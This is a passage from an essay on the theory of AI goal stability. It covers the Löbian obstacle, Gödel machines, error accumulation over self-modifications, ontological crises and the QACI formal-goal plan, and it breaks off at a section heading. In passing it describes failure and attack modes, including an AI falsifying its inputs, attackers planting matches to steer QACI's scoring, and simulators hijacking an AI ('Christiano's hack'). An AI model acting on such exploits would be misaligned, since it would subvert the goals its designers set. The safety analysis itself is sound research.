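The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T doesn't prove P. Then adding "P is false" to T gives another consistent system, S. If T proved "if T proves P, then P is true", S could prove that T doesn't prove P, and therefore that S itself is consistent, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

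### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modification in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. To illustrate their argument, suppose the seed bank AI from the previous section takes an action only if T proves that the seeds will survive if it does. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

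1. By its own rule, the AI needs T to prove that the seeds will survive if it builds the successor.
2. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, so it reasons from the successor's code. The code permits an action only after finding a proof in T that the seeds will survive it.
3. T can therefore prove "for every action the successor takes, T proves that the seeds will survive it".
4. The AI needs the same sentence without the words "T proves that". To remove them, T has to prove "if T proves that the seeds will survive an action, they will survive it".
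5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this about a particular action only if it already proves that the seeds will survive that action. The AI would have to find those proofs itself, action by action, and it was building a successor to avoid exactly that.
6. The AI has no proof, so it doesn't build the successor.

The AI gets stuck even if every theorem of T is true and the successor would have looked after the seeds perfectly. The same problem arises when the AI doesn't build a new successor, because leaving itself running overnight means handing over to a later agent with the same rule and the same T. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks why an agent that doesn't trust its own reasoning should even value its continued existence.

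The AI can get past step 4 if it uses a stronger system than its successor does. Let T₁ be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true. An AI that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but anything that successor builds must use a system weaker than T. If an AI starts with 100 such assumptions stacked on top of T, its successors will be back to using T within 100 generations. Starting with an infinite stack doesn't help, because the first successor would have to use a finite number of the assumptions. Each generation would also be able to prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

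Designers could sensibly start by adding an exception that lets the AI build anything with the same rule and the same T. But the AI could then never improve its logic, and it could not assess a successor that reasons safely in some other way.

### Two ways around the obstacle

Benya Fallenstein proposed parametric polymorphism, a way for every generation to use the same system. The system has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. It also has an extra axiom: if κ is greater than 0, then whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The seed bank AI now acts only if it can prove that the seeds will survive for the next κ days.

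If the AI builds a successor today that takes over tomorrow and follows the same rule, the successor will act only on proofs that the seeds survive for κ days from tomorrow. The axiom lets the AI conclude from this that they survive for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. The AI can check for itself that they survive today, which completes the κ days its own rule requires, so it may build the successor. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

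The drawback is that the AI can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, the axiom would let it prove its own consistency. As far as the AI can prove, its guarantee might cover no days. Someone who already trusts T can see that the guarantee covers any number of days. The axiom is trivially true when κ is 0, so everything the system proves is true for 0. This makes the axiom true when κ is 1, and so on. The AI can't follow this reasoning within its own system, because the reasoning depends on trusting T from the start.

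James Payor explains a second remedy in *Working through a small tiling result* and notes that someone had suggested it 13 years earlier. In his example, a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate. If a program accepts a successor only when it can prove that the successor and every program after it will take the chocolate, the program can't accept itself, for the reason in step 5.

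Payor changes what the program has to prove. A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and only accepts successors that T proves are good in this same sense. To accept itself, the program has to prove that it only accepts successors that T proves good. The proof is trivial because the program's code imposes this condition directly.

This program concludes only that each of its descendants will come with a proof. Somebody who trusts T has to infer from this that the descendants will take the chocolate. The program also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that accepts a successor when it finds a proof that a proof exists. Payor calls the solution brittle, because it works only where a designer can insert the extra layer of proof in the right place.

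Both remedies rely on the designers' trust in T. That may be acceptable for a formal-goal AI, because the designers have to trust some mathematics anyway. They need the AI to keep its goal, whether or not it can prove that it will.

It is less clear that a practical AI would face the obstacle, since people make important decisions without proofs. The usual defence of the research is that someone planning a billion changes to their own mind would need more confidence in each one than ordinary judgement provides. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's work, and one reviewer took MIRI to believe that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical, robust reasoners. The published response disputed that wording. The belief would need its own argument, and the probabilistic results below are some evidence against it.

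### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is an improvement. One part of the program deals with the world while another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the goal and the program itself. If it proves that switching to a new program now has a higher expected score than continuing to search, it switches. Any part can change, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore improvements whose benefits it can't prove.

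Löb's theorem makes that limitation more serious than it may sound. To show that a switch is worthwhile, the machine has to work out how the new program will perform, including how it will go on to rewrite itself. If those later rewrites depend on proofs from the same axioms, the machine can prove that each one will come with a proof of its benefits. It can't conclude from this that the rewrites will be beneficial, because that inference is step 4 again. It may still approve a rewrite whose effects it can calculate without relying on later proofs, but this could limit it to modest changes rather than the larger ones that make self-improvement interesting.

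Recent systems named after the Gödel machine rely on tests instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code, producing a family tree of versions. Earlier systems of this kind built new versions from those that scored best on programming benchmarks, assuming these would also have the best descendants. Wang and colleagues found that a higher-scoring version can have worse descendants than a lower-scoring one, and they propose judging a version by how well all its descendants perform. Their work concerns coding ability, but a version's own test results could be an equally poor guide to what goals its descendants will pursue.

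Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues for a return to proofs, with self-modifying programs required to attach one to each modification. In Amin's view, advances in software verification and language models make this more realistic than it used to be. If the proof checker stayed fixed, such a system would not have to justify its own axioms. This is another form of the hard-coded exception and has the same drawback, since nothing could improve the checker.

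### Trust in one's later beliefs

A proof-based agent needs to know that whatever it proves is true. An agent that works with probabilities could make do with a weaker assurance, that whatever it comes to think likely is probably true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that any particular agent would trust its successor.

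Logical induction supplies part of what is missing. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a self-trust theorem, which says roughly that

P_n(φ_n | P_f(n)(φ_n) > p) ≳ p

Here P_n is the reasoner's credence on day *n*, and *f*(*n*) is some later day. If the reasoner learned only that its later credence in a statement would be above 95%, it would give the statement at least about 95% today. This trust is Vingean because the reasoner doesn't need to know how it will calculate the later credence. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because with a sharp threshold, a statement such as "tomorrow my credence in this very statement will be below 50%" would cause a contradiction.

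The theorem isn't enough for an AI to approve a successor. Like the other results on logical induction, it holds only in the long run, and it covers the later credences of the same reasoner, not those of a redesigned one. It also covers only beliefs. An AI about to hand over control also has to know how its successor will choose actions, because two agents with identical beliefs can act very differently if one seeks high scores and the other seeks low ones.

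### Agents that have no wish to modify themselves

Demski and colleagues call a property of an agent "tiling" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. The property then repeats over time, as tiles repeat across a floor. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times.

Their easiest result is for the updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume a fair world, where payoffs depend on how an agent behaves and not on how it works inside. Suppose one policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, while another has it only pretend to solder and then act as the rewired robot would have. The two policies produce the same outward behavior, so in a fair world they score the same. The agent therefore never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.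 The extortionist in the previous section would break the fairness assumption, because he responds to the AI's goal itself.

Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. They also study an updateless agent that chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too.

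To prove that this agent doesn't want to modify itself either, Demski and colleagues assume that such failures don't occur. They also assume that the agent knows it will follow its decision rule later, though it needn't know what the rule will recommend. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't trigger another modification. The agent must also, in effect, know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that it comes close to assuming away the problem.

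The limit on modifications rules out most of what people mean by self-improvement, since a new planner would change an AI's response to nearly everything. The limit could probably be loosened a good deal, but it probably couldn't be removed, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself and so can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

An updateless agent that uses logical induction instead of ideal probabilities acts on the inductor's earliest beliefs, which can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses what it has since worked out unless it has a good reason not to, but they could not yet say how to build one. They describe all their theorems as sketches.

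Demski's *Understanding Trust project update*, from January 2026, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The earlier work treated self-modifications as a special class of actions that always succeeded. In the newer work, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability that the agent has to estimate. This also covers accidents like the Mars rover's. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, his current project uses one logical inductor to represent human science and philosophy and another to represent AI progress, to study when the first should trust the second.

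*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated and apparently unreviewed note, claims to weaken the chess assumption. It argues that if the agent's estimate of its best later choice is wrong by at most ε, no self-modification can look more than ε better to the agent than leaving itself unchanged. As the agent learns, the average error shrinks to zero. One version of the argument requires the agent to keep exploring its environment, a habit that a goal-preserving agent may want to remove from itself.

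### When a small error can grow

A bound of ε limits only how much an agent loses as judged at the moment it decides. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that an agent can stay within this bound and still suffer enormous losses later.

They took over the model of Everitt and colleagues, with its discount factor γ, but replaced the perfect agent with an ε-optimiser: at launch, the expected total of what it will do, including its rewrites, is within ε of the best possible. Let the loss at step *t* be the difference in expected score, from that step onwards, between keeping the original policy and using whatever policy the agent has by then. In the worst case this loss can reach about

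min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the highest total any agent can get, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. If ε is 0.01, the agent at launch is within 0.01% of that maximum.

| Steps since launch | Worst-case loss out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 900 | 85 |
| 917 or more | 100 |

A score 917 steps away counts for about a ten-thousandth of a score today. A rewrite that makes the seed bank AI neglect the seeds forever from day 917 therefore lowers its discounted total, as calculated at launch, by only about 0.01. A perfect optimiser would still refuse the rewrite, but one that tolerates errors of 0.01 might accept it. Heavier discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.9 and the same relative error tolerance, the agent could lose everything after 88 steps.

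The same AI could also accept a rewrite that would ruin everything if the AI made some rare observation. If it gives that observation a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average loss would again be about 0.01, so it could accept the risk.

Tětek and colleagues found, however, that if an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too steep a discount rate, its loss has a limit that doesn't grow with time. The agent keeps doing what seems best given its errors, and it avoids rewriting itself in ways that seem bad given those errors. The limit may not be small. With γ = 0.99, beliefs that are wrong by 0.1% at each step can reduce the agent's utility by up to 18 out of a possible 100.

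These losses are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume an agent that can rewrite itself completely at any time and that nobody can correct. If the designers really care less about the distant future, the losses hardly matter to them. The danger is greatest if they care about the long run and discount the future only to make the calculations manageable.

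The growth is possible because the agent had to be nearly optimal only at launch. This suggests checking every new version and requiring it to be within ε of the best from that day onwards, so that the loss would never exceed ε. The check would have to come from a part of the system that was more careful than the agent itself.

### The arithmetic of many modifications

An AI might also corrupt its goal by accident. Suppose each modification has a 0.1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, and that a corrupted goal never recovers. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 modifications is

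0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

To have a 99% chance of keeping its goal through 1,000 modifications, the AI would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per modification. For a million modifications, it would need a rate of about 1 in 100 million.

The assumption that a corrupted goal never recovers is a fair one, because a goal-preserving AI would protect the corrupted goal too.

The error rate needn't stay constant, since a more capable AI may also be better at checking its work. A commenter on Payor's post suggested requiring only that the risk shrink fast enough to keep the goal's chance of surviving every modification close to 1. If the *n*th modification has a risk of 0.001/*n*², the goal has a 99.8% chance of surviving any number of modifications. If the risk is 0.001/*n*, the chance approaches zero, but it would take about 10^301 modifications to fall to one half. Later versions may also be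 harder to check, so the risk could rise.

Keeping several copies of the goal helps if the AI repairs them regularly. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with an independent 0.1% chance of corruption at each modification, and restores all three to the majority version after every modification. It loses the goal only if at least two copies are corrupted during the same modification, which has a chance of about 3 in a million, so the goal has a 99.7% chance of surviving 1,000 modifications. If the AI compares the copies only at the end, each has a 37% chance of being intact, and the chance that at least two are intact is 31%, which is worse than keeping a single copy.

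A simple way for an AI to protect its goal is to compare each new version with a protected original. If each modification had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the goal, a comparison that caught 99% of corruptions would lower that risk to 1 in 100,000, and the goal would have about a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 modifications. This check is easier for a formal goal than for one learned from feedback, because a computer can compare two formulas symbol by symbol. Leake's expectation that an AI's copies would almost never get corrupted is therefore reasonable for the formula itself.

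It is much less reasonable for the rest of the program, because the comparison would miss an edit like the flipped sign in the earlier example. To catch that, the AI would have to check what the new program does with the formula, and no method can decide this for every program. Most of the 0.1% would probably come from the rest of the program, and a spare copy of the formula wouldn't reduce that part.

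Making fewer modifications helps only if each one stays as safe. If each modification has a 0.1% risk of losing the goal, the goal has a 90% chance of surviving 100 of them. But if the AI gets down to 100 by combining ten changes into each one, and the risk of each rises to 1%, the chance falls to 37%, the same as for 1,000 separate modifications at 0.1% each.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption, though dropping it can move the figure in either direction. The calculation needs only that each modification has a 0.1% chance of corrupting a goal that has survived so far. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the AI's method of checking is flawed, which gives every modification a 1% chance of corrupting the goal. Otherwise the method is sound and every modification is safe. The average risk per modification is still 0.1%, but the goal has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 modifications,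 because errors occur only if the method is flawed.

The same flaw would undo much of the benefit of redundancy. Three copies that depend on one faulty checker can all fail together, as can a thousand successors that inherit it. Errors can also make further errors more likely. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent's parts can have conflicting goals, and a part that has begun to pursue a different goal might interfere with the checks that would expose it. A protected original therefore helps most if the AI can't alter either the original or the mechanism that compares against it, even if it tries.

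## When the AI replaces its picture of the world

An AI can lose its goal even if its code works correctly, because the goal may refer to things that don't exist in the AI's new model of the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it's no longer obvious how it should score anything.

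The AI's decision rule takes a list of possible worlds, multiplies each world's probability by its score, and adds up the results. An ordinary update, such as learning that a heater has broken, shifts probability between worlds on the list, all of which already have scores. In an ontological crisis, the AI replaces the list itself, and the goal may not assign scores to the new worlds.

Wanting to keep its goal doesn't help the AI much. The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues judges a possible change to its goal by its current goal. After a crisis, that goal has no scores for the worlds the agent now believes in, so the agent can't use it to choose between ways of extending the goal to those worlds.

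An ideal reasoner could avoid replacing its list of hypotheses by starting with every one it might ever need. But then the designers would have to score all the worlds those hypotheses describe before launch, including worlds whose physics nobody has thought of. They could instead define the goal over the AI's inputs, which stay the same under any physics, but de Blanc rejected this because the AI might falsify its inputs.

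### A goal about diamonds

The standard thought experiment is the diamond maximiser, a machine with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The basic version leaves out further difficulties that the companion entry *diamond maximizer* mentions, such as other agents that can predict the machine.

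The essay *ontology identification* starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. The programs that predict best presumably contain some representation of the world. But there is no general rule for finding the part of an arbitrary program that represents diamonds, so the designers can't tell AIXI what to count as a diamond.

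Suppose the programmers restrict the AI's hypotheses so that each one contains a definite amount of diamond. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, so the AI considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6, and the goal counts type-6 objects bound to exactly four others.

Then the AI sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't adopt quantum physics, because none of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe. The simplest explanation left is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's webcam. The AI will try to maximise the amount of diamond in that outer universe. Nobody knows what it would do to ours, but there is little reason to expect it to make diamonds here.

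This AI behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but doesn't care about anything made of them. Every real diamond is made of quarks, so the AI acts as if no real diamond matters.

A person who wanted diamonds would probably decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. The essay calls this step "utility rebinding" and says there is no known candidate formula for it, even for a machine with unlimited computing power. Any formula would also have to cover cases that the old goal never addressed. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and physics can't determine whether a diamond made of it should count. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as ours in different proportions.

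A realistic AI might have this problem long before it discovered new physics. It would use different descriptions for different purposes, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If an ordinary software improvement gave it a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a formula that refers to type-6 objects could stop matching anything.

The AI could ask its programmers what to do. But if its goal defines a programmer as something made of carbon atoms, it may not be able to find any programmers either.

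### Translating the scores

De Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal between two small models, each with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the AI acts, the state changes with some probability, and the AI receives an observation. The possible actions and observations are the same in both models, so they can be used to compare the models.

The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state *s*, it gives the probability that *s* corresponds to each old state *o*. The score of a new state is then the average score of its old counterparts:

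U_new(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

To choose φ, de Blanc looks for the map that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. He pairs it with a return map φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. Write T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for the effects of action *x* in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ for the observations each model predicts in each state. The maps should satisfy

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ for every action x, and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

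The AI should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict what an action does there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the opposite direction. A search program adjusts both translations to reduce the total mismatch.

De Blanc tested this on an AI that thinks it's in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table gives the best map from ten runs, with values rounded. The third column shows De Blanc's goal, and the fourth applies his map to a different goal.

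| New square | Old counterpart | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the AI goes to the new right end, which seems sensible, but the old right end was also three steps from the left end. If the programmers chose it because parcels arrive three steps from the left door, the AI should now stand on square 4. De Blanc mentions this square as a less plausible answer. Neither model records why the programmers wanted the AI to stand at the old right end, so the reason can't be determined by comparing only the models.

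The fourth column has the same ambiguity. The old third square was both third from the left and next to the right end, and these are now different squares. The map gives full marks to the square next to the end and half marks to the one third from the left, but a designer might have wanted the reverse.

The choice of map is arbitrary if two states differ only in their scores. Suppose the AI's goal is for a coin to show heads, but the coin lies in a sealed box that the AI can neither open nor affect. The new model also has a heads state and a tails state. Matching heads with heads satisfies every condition, but because de Blanc deliberately ignores the labels on states, so does matching heads with tails, which reverses the goal. Larger models usually have more structure to distinguish their states, but people do care about things they will never see or influence.

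Translation can also lose information. If the AI translates the new middle square into the old model and back, it returns to that square only 28% of the time. De Blanc's search also found several local optima, depending on where it started. He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped others would find better ones. He suggested that designers could translate the goal into a whole family of models before switching the AI on, but this helps only if the family includes the model the AI eventually needs.

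### Pointing at data instead of diamonds

Formal-goal alignment tries to avoid having to translate the AI's goal into a new world-model by defining the goal only in terms of data and computations. QACI, for example, scores actions by what a past person would have answered. Its actions are strings of bits, and the formula gives each of them a score whatever the AI believes about physics. The AI can therefore replace its world-model completely and still have a fully defined goal, though there is a danger that the goal refers to the wrong thing.

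The formula has to search descriptions of whole worlds to find the question data. Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* illustrates this search with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Each guess about where the data is takes the form of a program that reads the whole grid at one moment and outputs a string. The guess counts only if the string matches the question exactly.

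A program could contain a copy of the question and ignore the grid. To prevent this, the question has to be very large, and the formula gives more weight to simpler programs. Suppose the weight halves with each extra bit of length. A program that carries a gigabyte of data then has a weight of about 2^−8,000,000,000, whereas one that needs 10,000 bits of directions to find the same data in the grid has a weight of 2^−10,000. Almost all the weight therefore goes to programs that find the data in the world.

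In the full draft, Leake and Persson replace the grid with the states of a universal quantum Turing machine, which can run any quantum algorithm given the right starting tape. A program that reads a laptop's memory out of quantum fields would look very different from one that reads it out of classical atoms, but both have to pass the same test, which isn't defined in terms of fields or atoms.

The draft uses two more large files to identify the right world and the right period of history. People produce one before the question and the other between the question and the AI's launch, and the formula looks for a question that lies between them. The formula also favors sharing information, such as how to read a computer's memory out of physics, between the programs that find the question and the answer, which makes them more likely to find both in the same way. Leake doesn't allow them to share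 information with the two large files, because a program could then return a file as a constant without finding it in the world.

Orthogonal's researchers consider the diamond goal harder than alignment. When a reader asked about research on recognising gliders, small patterns that travel across the Game of Life, they replied that even gliders seem incredibly complicated to point to in a way that survives a change of ontology. They also argue that QACI would cover the diamond goal, because if the person in the interval wanted diamonds, the AI would pursue diamonds.

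The question does seem easier to find than diamonds are. A file with one wrong bit is a different file, so there is no edge case like carbon-14. But QACI also has to work out what would have happened if the question had been a different string, and this brings edge cases back. For example, a program could insert the new question and also change the mood of the person who reads it. Leake admits that her first version of this step leaves a lot of freedom, "perhaps too much". The extra weight for altered worlds that share the real world's past reduces this freedom, but the formula then has to define similarity.

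The hypothetical person also has to write the scoring rule. If the rule refers to suffering or freedom, they have to define these in mathematics that will still make sense under laws of physics they may not know. QACI gives them a lot of time for this, but it is the same kind of problem the designers wanted to avoid.

### Matches in the wrong place and worlds left out

The formula can also find the question in the wrong place. Leake distinguishes accidental matches, where the data appears by chance, from planted ones. She hopes the scorings from accidental matches will be random noise that mostly cancels out when the formula averages them with the genuine ones.

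Matches planted by an attacker won't cancel out. Suppose genuine matches have 90% of the weight and give action A a score of 0.8 and action B a score of 0.7. The attacker controls the other 10% and gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. The weighted average is then 0.72 for A and 0.73 for B, so B scores higher even though the genuine matches favor A.

A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72

B: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

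The AI will choose B. An attacker with this much weight could not make it choose an action that the genuine scoring puts at zero, because that action's total score would reach only 0.1. But an AI choosing among a huge number of actions will probably have many that score nearly as well as the best, and the attacker could determine which of those it takes.

An attacker might not need to know what the question data is. If every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens in some branch of the universe, a civilisation could generate random files and be sure that any given file would appear in some branch. Leake doesn't know whether this would let aliens take over the search, and wants someone with a better grasp of physics to look into it. Another open problem is that somebody might launch a hostile AI during the hypothetical person's week.

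The diamond maximiser has a similar weakness if it identifies diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. An objection known as "Christiano's hack" is that distant superintelligences could simulate AIs that receive the same data. If an AI couldn't distinguish itself from those simulations, the most probable cause of its data would be whatever the superintelligences wanted it to be.

The other danger is that the formula leaves out the true world, as the atoms-only AI did. Leake assumes that universes run in discrete computational steps. If physics is continuous, she would approximate it ever more precisely, so that any finite piece of history eventually becomes indistinguishable from the original. She chose a quantum machine because an ordinary computer may need exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics. The formula gives later steps less weight, so on an ordinary computer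 our world might have had hardly any.

These are assumptions about physics, even though atoms don't appear in the formula. One speaker in the dialogue asks whether the mathematics could be repaired if this view is wrong, and is told that it depends on how the view is wrong.

Such a mistake would probably do less damage to QACI than to the diamond maximiser. If the formula left out our world, it might still include a computable world that simulated ours. An accurate simulation could be enough for QACI, because a simulated copy of a file is the same file and a simulated person would give the same answer as the real one, whereas a simulated diamond contains no carbon. However, the simulation might not be accurate, and whoever ran it could interfere.

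### Whether the AI's mathematics could change

One reader, Roman Leventov, warned that an AI's mathematics could drift along with its other ideas. He cited recent human work such as univalent foundations, a proposal to build mathematics on something other than sets, and concluded that alignment has to be a continuous process and can't depend on one clever piece of mathematics.

Most of a formal goal would survive a change in the AI's mathematical foundations, because the change wouldn't affect what a given program prints. Set theories differ on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers, for example, but whether a particular program halts doesn't depend on the answer.

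QACI is more exposed to changes in the AI's view of mathematics than the π goal is, because its formula includes infinite sums and refers to programs that halt on every input. An AI that adopted stronger axioms could prove that more programs do this, and would revise its estimate of the formula's value. This is ordinary learning if every program either halts on every input or doesn't, whether or not anyone can prove which. But some mathematicians deny that a statement is true or false before there is a way to prove or refute it. An AI that came to agree with them might decide that parts of the formula have no definite value.

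Designers could reduce this risk by limiting the length and running time of every program in the formula. The score would then be the output of one enormous computation that is certain to finish, and almost every school of mathematics accepts that such a computation has a definite result. But the limits might exclude something that matters, such as a world that takes too long to compute.

Leventov also argued that a goal that starts out aligned can become misaligned as people's and AIs' models and values drift apart. Even if mathematics and the formula stayed the same, the goal could become misaligned because the people it was meant to serve came to want something else, unless the hypothetical person had allowed for that. This seems to me a more serious worry than a revolution in set theory.

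### Concepts that survive a change of model

The other response to ontological crises is to look for concepts that any good model of the world would contain. An AI whose goal was defined in those concepts could replace its theory of physics and still find what the goal refers to.

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why this is difficult for human values. People care about other people, trees and cars, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People want these things to actually go well, not just appear to. But an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds might learn that they prefer worlds where genocides stay out of the news.

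The AI should therefore aim at the real things, not people's estimates of them. But some latent variables don't correspond to anything real. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, and an AI can't make them happy if there are none. The AI may predict badly if it uses the human's model of the world, but if it uses a better one, the things the human cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth is more hopeful that a better model would still include trees, because examining one tree tells you something about others, and even an alien with very different concepts could notice that pattern.

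Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this hope into a theorem. Alice and Bob have different models of the same world. They agree on how to pick out two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, and they make the same predictions about them:

P_A(X₁, X₂) = P_B(X₁, X₂)

Each also has a latent variable Λ that fully explains the connection between the two parts, so that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part from the other. This condition is called mediation:

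P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whichever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her variable can also be worked out from either part alone. They call this redundancy:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is the main example. In a gas at equilibrium, one can estimate the temperature accurately from either of two well-separated regions. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no information about the other.

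Redundancy is necessary because Bob could choose X₁ itself as his variable. X₁ fully explains the connection between the two parts, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's variable must then be calculable from X₁ alone. Bob could also choose X₂, so her variable must be calculable from X₂ alone as well. Redundancy is also sufficient, because any variable that fully explains the connection must contain any information found in both parts.

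The theorem still applies when there are small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results usually match. Given the second batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the first batch's result is about 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. By the theorem, the average uncertainty about that result given the coin's bias is then at most about 0.12 bits.

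One advantage over de Blanc's search is that Alice can check her own variable without knowing what model Bob will use. So designers could in principle test whether a concept will survive a physics that nobody has discovered yet. They would still have to assume that the new physics agrees with the old about the two chosen parts and explains the whole connection between them, but it could differ on everything else.

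But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from each part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Nobody has shown that wellbeing or freedom meets these conditions even approximately. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, says the literature still lacks precisely worked examples. One commenter doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, since stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

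Even temperature may depend on the observer's choices. One critic of the wider idea argues that physicists have to decide how coarsely to describe a gas before they can connect its temperature to the motion of its particles. The theorem allows such choices, because Alice and Bob have to agree on X₁ and X₂ beforehand.

The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. For the diamond maximiser, this could leave the carbon-14 question open. "Atoms with carbon's chemistry" and "atoms with carbon's chemistry and six neutrons" might both be natural, and the old goal doesn't distinguish between them. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that the right way to resolve such a mismatch depends on the preferences of the agent whose values are at stake, so nobody should impose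 a general rule from outside. QACI would leave the decision to the hypothetical person, who might well use natural latents to write it down.

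## Acting before the goal is well understood

An AI could do great harm in its first week because it still has only a rough idea of what its goal requires, even if it keeps that goal whenever it rewrites itself or revises its understanding of physics. Leake recognises this danger and distinguishes between a goal that eventually leads to a good outcome and an AI that behaves well along the way.

### Eventual and continuous alignment

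A goal is eventually aligned if pursuing it leads to good outcomes once whatever pursues it is capable enough. Leake works on formal goals mainly because designers can ask whether a goal has this property before they know what will pursue it. They ask whether maximising the formal expression with unlimited abilities would produce a good world, and she thinks that in the limit the answer doesn't depend on the machine. An AI is continuously aligned if it acts well at every stage, including before it reaches that level of capability.

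Write Q(c) for the outcome when an AI of capability *c* pursues the goal, and c₀ for the AI's capability at launch.

Eventual: there is some level c* such that Q(c) is good for all c ≥ c*

Continuous: Q(c) is good for all c ≥ c₀

Eventual alignment allows any outcome while the AI is below c*, so it guarantees continuous alignment only if the AI starts at or above c*. Nobody knows how to calculate c* for a goal like QACI.

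Eighteenth-century doctors often bled patients whom they sincerely wanted to save, where a modern doctor with the same goal gives antibiotics. Some of those earlier patients would have done better without a doctor. An agent with a good goal can therefore be worse than no agent if it doesn't understand how to achieve that goal, and it becomes more dangerous if its ability to act improves before its understanding does.

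In *my current outlook on ai risk mitigation*, Leake expects that an AI that picks the highest-scoring action will maximise its goal "at least eventually", but says getting from there to continuous alignment could be hard. She writes that an AI behaves radically differently at superhuman levels than it does while it runs on little computing power and hasn't yet understood that it is part of the world, that resources help with most goals, or that better decision theories exist.

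### Becoming capable in the right order

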